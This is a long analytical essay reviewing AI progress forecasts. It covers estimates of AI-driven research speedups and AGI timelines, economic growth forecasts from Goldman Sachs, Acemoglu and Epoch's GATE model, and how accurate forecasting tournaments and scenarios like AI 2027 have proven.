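Five days after METR's report came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. The measured rate was 1.9 times the old one, and adding 80 percent of that 0.9 increase to 1 also gives about 1.7. The team estimated that this speedup put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

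The team used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which AI replaces human researchers.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
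| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027, if AI can accelerate its own progress through software alone |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 were between 35 and 65 percent.

The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. It comes from simulations that had looked very unlikely in August, and it depends on one uncertain figure. When the team also required that the acceleration in May had been only 1.2-fold, the dates moved later. The team investigated why its model had been so wrong but reached no strong conclusions, so the flaw may still be there. The simpler methods are less fragile, but most use data from the same company.

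The forecasts also assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The team adopted this assumption for all its forecasts in August, after finding that its members had been making different ones. The November post urges companies to pause or slow down, so if they do, a later date would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he later grew less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may need data from other fields before it can match experts at everything, and that data could be slow to collect. People who expect long timelines mostly disagree with the project about this step, which METR did not study. The objection does not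 affect the forecast for AI that excels at AI research, but it weakens the forecast of 35 to 65 percent for AI that matches top experts in every field.

His next objection is more damaging to the date for AI researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to give them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), published six days later, he applies a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

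Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples the work that researchers do and the company triples its experiment compute to match, software progress triples. Measured in logarithms, 55 percent of that gain comes from labor and 45 percent from chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. The distinction between labor and chips matters for a forecast because a company can't keep multiplying its chips as quickly as it can improve its software, even if AI is arguably still the indirect cause of the gain from chips because it made the extra ones worth using.

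Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that staff report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speedup is worth as much to the company as every employee doing four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Tadepalli calculates that with a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI, and he suspects that few of those researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

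The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, so the answer leaves out whatever help it provided, and because OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. But a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than one about how many times faster they feel. The gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide to treat 12 as a measurement.

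His evidence from Google DeepMind is suggestive but not decisive. DeepMind's public models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, although its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. If AI's help were the main driver of progress, the company with the most help should have been pulling ahead. But Anthropic's best models may still be unreleased, so we can't tell how large its lead is by comparing public models.

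The project's November post came out before these objections and answers only some of them. It warns that staff may overstate their speedups. The straight-line forecast doesn't depend on AI having caused the acceleration, so it still gives 2027 if the recent pace continues. The forecast would fail if extra chips for experiments caused much of the acceleration and Anthropic could not keep adding them as fast. To judge how likely that is, outsiders would need to know how quickly the company's experiment compute has grown.

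## Economic forecasts from investment banks and consultancies

Investment banks and consultancies start from a rough description of AI's abilities and estimate how much more the economy would produce if businesses used them. A forecast of when AI could replace AI researchers would not show investors how fast the economy will grow, because businesses may take years to use what AI can do and a lot of work is physical. Academic economists often use the same method as the banks and consultancies, but estimates for the United States range from about 1 percent of extra output over ten years to about 15 percent.

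### The task-based method

Forecasters begin with a list of the tasks in each occupation. They judge which ones AI can do, assume how much money it saves on each and how quickly businesses adopt it, and add up the effect on output. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turns the last step into one multiplication:

Productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

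Suppose a tenth of an economy's costs go on tasks that AI makes 30 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same things for 3 percent less and use the savings to produce more. This result, called Hulten's theorem, is a good approximation when the changes are small.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated his estimate in 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists its inputs next to those of 13 other forecasts. AI could help with about 20 percent of US tasks, and businesses could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these, AI would cut labor costs by 27 percent. Labor is only part of what a task costs, so the saving in total costs is smaller. Acemoglu's result implies about 15.4 percent:

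4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.71%

That is the whole gain over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because most studies of AI's savings looked at tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell below 0.53 percent.

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out AI's effect on research, which could plausibly double productivity growth. Faster research can raise growth every year, while making a task cheaper raises output only once. The objection is strong and applies to most task-based forecasts, including those with much higher numbers.

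### Why Goldman Sachs got a much larger number

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and rates their difficulty from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could handle 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity, up to difficulty level 4. This would include reviewing a budget (level 4) but not studying international tax law (level 6). They also excluded occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of US work.

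The bank then assumed that about 7 percent of workers would lose their jobs and mostly move to slightly less productive ones, while most of the rest would get more done. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, would grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years. That would double its recent pace and leave output about 15 percent higher. Under other assumptions, the yearly boost ranged from 0.3 to 3 points.

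According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, the bank's economists gave two reasons why their forecast differs from Acemoglu's: how much work AI will automate, and how easily workers will move to other productive jobs. On the first, the two estimates of what AI could do are similar, at 19.9 percent of tasks for Acemoglu and 25 percent for Goldman. But Acemoglu then counted only the tasks worth automating within ten years, whereas Goldman counted everything that businesses would eventually automate. Goldman's ten-year period also starts only when about half of businesses have adopted AI.

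Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 percent, including the effect of the investment that higher productivity attracts. If businesses automated 25 percent of tasks instead of 4.6 percent, his estimate would rise to about 6 percent. Most of the remaining gap with Goldman's forecast comes from different assumptions about how much more productive each worker becomes. New jobs for displaced workers explain little of it, since Goldman's yearly boost was still 1.2 points when it assumed that nobody lost a job. For people who keep their jobs, the bank relied on studies of companies that had already adopted AI, where productivity grew by a median of 2.6 points a year more. Those studies covered older kinds of AI, and companies that adopt a technology early often have the most to gain from it, so their results are a weak basis for a forecast about the whole workforce.

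Goldman's most quoted figure, a 7 percent increase in world output (almost $7 trillion a year), is harder to trace. The bank estimated that AI would add 1.4 points a year to productivity growth in the countries it covers, or about 15 percent over ten years. The countries left out may explain some of the difference, but the bank did not show the calculation.

Other forecasters have put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make US output 1.5 percent higher by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's productivity gain. Like Acemoglu, it assumes that only 23 percent of the exposed work is worth automating, but it counts 40 percent of the economy as exposed instead of 20. Cunningham reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using their own reading of the evidence,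 got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's 0.07.

The consultancy McKinsey estimated the combined value of 63 uses of generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, which The National (2023) describes as corporate profits. This total is not a growth forecast, because one company's profit can come at another's expense. McKinsey estimated that generative AI would raise annual productivity growth by a modest 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

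| Forecast | Work affected | Assumed gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks | Labor costs 27% lower | 0.71% in total over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 10% of GDP, possibly 15% later | Labor costs 25% lower, later 40% | 1.5% in total by 2035 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 63 uses of AI | Value estimated use by use | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 25% of tasks | Gains at companies that adopted AI early | 1.5 points a year for ten years |

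### How Goldman's forecast has changed

The 1.5 points were an estimate of AI's potential, which Goldman considered too uncertain in March 2023 to include in its regular economic forecasts. By that October, it forecast that AI would add no more than 0.1 points to US growth before 2027. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost at 0.4 points by 2034, about a quarter of the better-known 1.5 points.

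Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs still assumed in October 2026 that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. This is surprising because the best AI systems can now do much of the work that the 2023 report assumed AI could not do. In that report, raising the limit on AI's abilities to level 6 nearly doubled the productivity boost.

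Briggs raised his estimate of the share of workers AI will displace. It had been 6 to 7 percent in August 2025 and was now up to 9 percent. He expected slower hiring to lower employment by another 3 percent, and the losses to come mainly in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

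### Epoch's GATE model

The task-based forecasts start from an assumption about how much work AI will do. Epoch's GATE model instead calculates that amount from how AI spending, automation and output affect one another. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI chips, to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. More chips and better algorithms allow larger training runs, which automate more tasks and raise output. Growth then leads to further growth, because the extra output can be invested in more AI workers, while the supply of human workers can't be increased quickly.

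With its default settings, the model gives world growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, about ten times the recent average. The results vary a lot with the inputs. Cunningham quotes one result in which growth passes 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and another in which growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent.

The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capital projects of all kinds that year, according to Epoch data that Karger and colleagues cite. Unlike the planner, real companies don't know whether AI will pay off, have to persuade lenders, and can't buy more chips than manufacturers produce.

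Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he does not expect 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. Very fast growth in GATE follows from the assumptions that AI can replace most labor and that money flows freely into chips.

### What economists expect

For their 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute, whose monthly LEAP panel uses similar scenarios.

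The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The growth rates are averages over the five years before each date.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | About 59% | 55% |
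| Unemployment | About 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the authors compared it with. Those eight, which included the regular forecasts of Goldman Sachs and the consultancy Deloitte, were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost. In that scenario, they expected productivity growth of 3.2 percent by 2030, 1.2 points higher than with slow AI progress. They therefore expected a boost similar to Goldman's central case from 2023 only if AI advances very quickly.

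Job losses in the rapid scenario are large, but unemployment barely rises because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. By 2050, 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work, compared with 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the difference is 11 million people, which the authors round to 10 million. About half of the total decline would happen anyway, mostly because the population is aging.

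Even in the rapid scenario, the highest median growth forecast for the late 2040s was the AI experts' 5.3 percent, far below GATE's 30 percent. The economists' most common reason for their forecasts was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when businesses would have had 20 years to adopt AI that can do most jobs. Earlier technologies also left most work to people, so they may be a poor guide to one that doesn't. The economists seem to have been less sure than their medians suggest. Their pooled ranges for the rapid scenario gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the late 2040s.

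The sample is another reason for caution. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3 percent, finished the survey. The final sample included only two economists from the group of well-known names. As with LEAP, weighting the answers can't show what the people who didn't take part think.

### Forecasts and results so far

Goldman's forecasts of AI spending have been much too low. In 2023 it expected AI investment to approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025 (Goldman Sachs, *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*). Even if only half of the $448 billion that the five American companies spent in 2025 was for AI, they alone exceeded that worldwide forecast. In June 2024, Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024) put capital spending on AI at over $1 trillion "in coming years". Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that spending in 2026 alone has passed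 that amount.

The bank also wrote in March 2023 that US investment in AI could approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030. US investment in AI hardware already exceeds its 2022 level by 2.1 percent of GDP. The two measures differ, because the forecast started from private investment in AI companies, but the forecast was clearly too low. A longer-range forecast from July 2023, reported in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade* (Kamel, 2023), looks better. Under that forecast, AI investment could reach 4 percent of US GDP within ten years.

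*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the bank found no such relationship across the economy, though it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. This does not contradict Goldman's forecast, which expects a ten-year boom to start when around half of US workplaces use AI. About 25 percent did in late 2026. But a forecast without a fixed starting date is very hard to prove wrong, so the bank's other prediction, of a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027, will be a better test.

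Employment shows a similar delay. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Its displacement estimate of 9 percent amounts to 15 million workers over a decade, or 125,000 a month. The count leaves out vacancies that companies never filled and teams that shrank as people left, and it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The bank's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

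Layoffs are not rising steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. These figures fit Briggs's view that companies are waiting for a recession, but they also fit the simpler explanation that his estimate is too high. The two explanations are hard to tell apart until a recession comes.

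For now, AI's clearest effect on jobs comes from building data centers. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction involved has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. As Lichtenberg notes, this work ends when the buildings are finished, so it is not evidence that AI is making other businesses more productive.

### What the firms stand to gain

*The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) opens with a warning that Goldman's business with companies its researchers cover could affect the report's objectivity. Goldman also discloses the details of its conflicts of interest in the report: it does business with a substantial share of these companies, it may trade in their securities, and its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. Companies that need to raise money for data centers are potential clients,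 so the bank has a reason to want investors to be optimistic about AI.

Not all of Goldman's research has been optimistic. The June 2024 report featured Acemoglu and Goldman's Jim Covello, who argued that AI was not designed to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost. The bank also reported finding no economy-wide productivity effect from AI at a time when its clients were spending heavily on it. Goldman's interests justify examining the assumptions behind its large estimates more than they justify dismissing the estimates.

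Consultancies have a more direct interest, because they sell advice on how to adopt AI and a large estimate of AI's value advertises that advice. Some of their estimates cover a single region. The National reports that Strategy& Middle East, part of PwC, forecast in 2023 that generative AI would bring the Gulf states about $23.5 billion in economic benefits by 2030. The rules for investment research require Goldman to publish its notices, but they generally don't apply to a consultancy's report on the economy.

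## How accurate the groups' forecasts have been

Goldman forecast a ten-year boom without fixing its starting date, so nobody can grade that forecast yet. Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. Many have come due, and AI has already passed the levels that some predicted for 2030. Most forecasters underestimated how fast these abilities would improve. They more often overestimated than underestimated how much the public and governments would react.

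### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. That September, it scored the 169 participants in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions were about tests of AI's abilities, and both groups had given the actual results low probabilities. The figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

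| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

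The experts did better each time. To see how much this should count, treat each group as a single forecaster and divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. For the Olympiad, the ratio is 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If they were independent, they would be strong evidence for the experts. Because they aren't, the evidence is nearer to 3 to 1, which is worth something but could easily be luck.

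Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts scored similarly partly because experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

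The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

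The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The result still weakens the case for groups that sell their judgment, and slightly strengthens it for groups such as Epoch that mostly extend trends. It does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

### LEAP's forecasts after a year

The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, began in 2025, and few of its questions have formally resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

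| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
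| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists by the end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts of FrontierMath scores were the most clearly wrong, because they were too low. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more by 2030, and AI passed 90 percent about four years early. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which AI had already beaten at the end of 2025.

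The programming result is less impressive than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 points, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, no model had solved more than one, but four models had solved three different problems between them. Todd gives a higher score, 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems. On either score, the experts' forecasts were too low, but only by a handful of problems.

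The experts' forecast for time horizons has not clearly failed. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to a little more than double by December. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

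The figure for AI-assisted work is too uncertain to count the forecast as a miss. The institute told panelists that the share was 2 percent in November 2024. The researchers who produced that estimate later replaced it with a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, which includes the 5.7 percent figure for a year later.

Todd blames his early errors on two things. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be close to a large jump in points. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. Almost the only people he found too optimistic were the leaders of AI companies, whose predictions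 for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

Comparisons like Todd's, however careful, tend to include too many underestimates of AI because they collect forecasts that events have already settled. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 if AI reaches the predicted level early, but it can't prove too high until 2030. For example, LEAP's median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 5 percent of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2030. If the true figure turns out to be 1 percent, nobody will know for years. Questions with a fixed date, like those in the 2022 tournament, don't have this problem.

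### The surprise in mathematics

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030, and 60 percent by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). If the chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50 percent in about 2038. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

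AI researchers were much further off. More than 1,000 of them, all of whom had published at leading conferences, took part in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, but it happened less than two years after the survey.

LEAP's forecast is harder to fault, because events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. The panelists' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Optimists cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". Skeptics quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.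 They also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

The optimists had better evidence, although it was a company statement of the kind outsiders have good reason to distrust. OpenAI reached the milestone first, a couple of months after DeepMind's 18 months had run out. The skeptics mistakenly relied on a historical rate that measured how fast human mathematicians work. Todd, who had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, was wrong for a different reason. He expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

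In November 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, on a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* On Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

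LEAP's question could still resolve as "No" for 2027. A "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and then a vote by five specialists that AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. If the institute has reported nothing by the deadline, the question will resolve as "No", and panelists who gave a 10 percent chance will receive an excellent score even though the result came 15 months before the deadline.

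### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario twice, on February 12 and August 16, 2026. For each numerical prediction, it estimates the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. For example, if a number reaches some level after six months in the scenario but takes eight months in reality, the pace is 75 percent.

The overall grade depends on how the graders combine these paces. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The simple average of all 15 is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives between 58 and 66 percent. It reported about 65 percent in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

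For example, suppose all seven computing predictions are at 100 percent and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are at 50. The average over predictions is 73 percent, but the average over categories is 60. The project had a good reason for choosing the less flattering average, since it is much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will buy.

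The August grade was 70 to 90 percent. The project had dropped some older predictions by then, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades don't cover the same predictions, and the rise may not mean that events had moved closer to the forecasts.

Some individual predictions were well off. In the scenario, AI scored 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, up from 72. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than valuations did in the scenario. The leading American companies were also closer together than in the scenario, within about two months of one another. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. In September 2026, the scenario's largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

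Other results depend on what the graders count as the prediction. The time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph the project originally published. The poor grade for how much AI speeds up research has a similar cause. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that it mostly reflects a revised estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than slower growth since then. The size of the largest training run can barely be graded because companies don't publish it.

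The project also uses the grade to forecast. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is a reasonable rough check on a model, but it relies heavily on the scenario's least dramatic chapters, because the 2027 events that *AI 2027* is famous for cannot be graded yet.

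### Forecasts one year ahead, and Epoch's own

Forecasters have been most accurate when predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents who worked in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the median predictions with the actual results.

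| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

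The FrontierMath forecast was not quite as good as it looks. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent around the time the survey opened, and the organizers later updated the reference figures, so people who answered late could forecast the score much more easily.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024; the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been much too pessimistic about revenue and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

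Epoch's own forecasts are harder to grade, since most of its work measures the present. A few of its projections have dates, but some can't be graded yet, such as its February 2025 estimate that AI could use about a tenth of American electricity by 2030. Readers can also go wrong by treating a measurement as a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that less than 70 percent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which between them had solved 57 percent at least once (Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists the analysis). Eleven months later, the best score was 94 percent. Epoch had made no claim about future models, but a reader who took 70 percent as a rough ceiling for the next year would have been badly wrong.

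### Politics, and who does the grading

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sorts the post's claims into hits and misses. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents, and he got the size of 2024's largest training run about right. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changes people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. The propaganda was milder than he feared, and the internet did not split that way. Nardo sees a similar miss in *AI 2027*, in which China merges its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

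Nardo's explanation is that technical progress follows trends anyone can extend on a graph, while no comparable trend exists for how a president or an electorate will react. That seems right, and it matters more as governments get involved. But revenue is a real-world effect with a clear trend, and forecasters still got it wrong by a factor of two in a single year.

Selection bias also makes the 2021 post look more impressive than it should. Many people were writing about the future of AI at the time, and this post became famous after its technical predictions came true. A fairer test would grade everyone who published such a scenario in 2021. *AI 2027* will provide better evidence because it was well known before anyone could check its predictions.

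Almost all of these grades come from people with a stake in them. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its own tournament, the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, and Todd and Cotra scored their own predictions. They have mostly graded themselves harshly and have published enough detail for others to repeat the calculations. But each had to decide which predictions to include and how to combine them. For *AI 2027*, changing the averaging method alone moves the result from about 60 percent to 84 percent.

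### What this means for forecasts of 2040

The people who did best on these questions disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

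Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores, such as those on FrontierMath, don't show whose AGI dates are more likely to be right, because forecasters can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. According to Epoch AI, this disagreement largely explains why Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's dates for AGI are decades apart. Lifland thinks high scores would mean AGI is close, while Erdil thinks most of the work needed to reach AGI would remain.

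Forecasters who have underestimated the pace of technical progress in several separate exercises should probably move their technical forecasts earlier. LEAP's panel has hardly done so. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, 15 percent of participants raised their answer by more than one level on its scale, and 11 percent lowered theirs by as much. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

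Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters have for decades tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether evidence or this tendency explains the change. The 2047 date was 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's conditional median of 2050 was also 24 years away when it was forecast in spring 2026.

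The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will barely distinguish the groups' accuracy, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99 percent and experts 91 percent.

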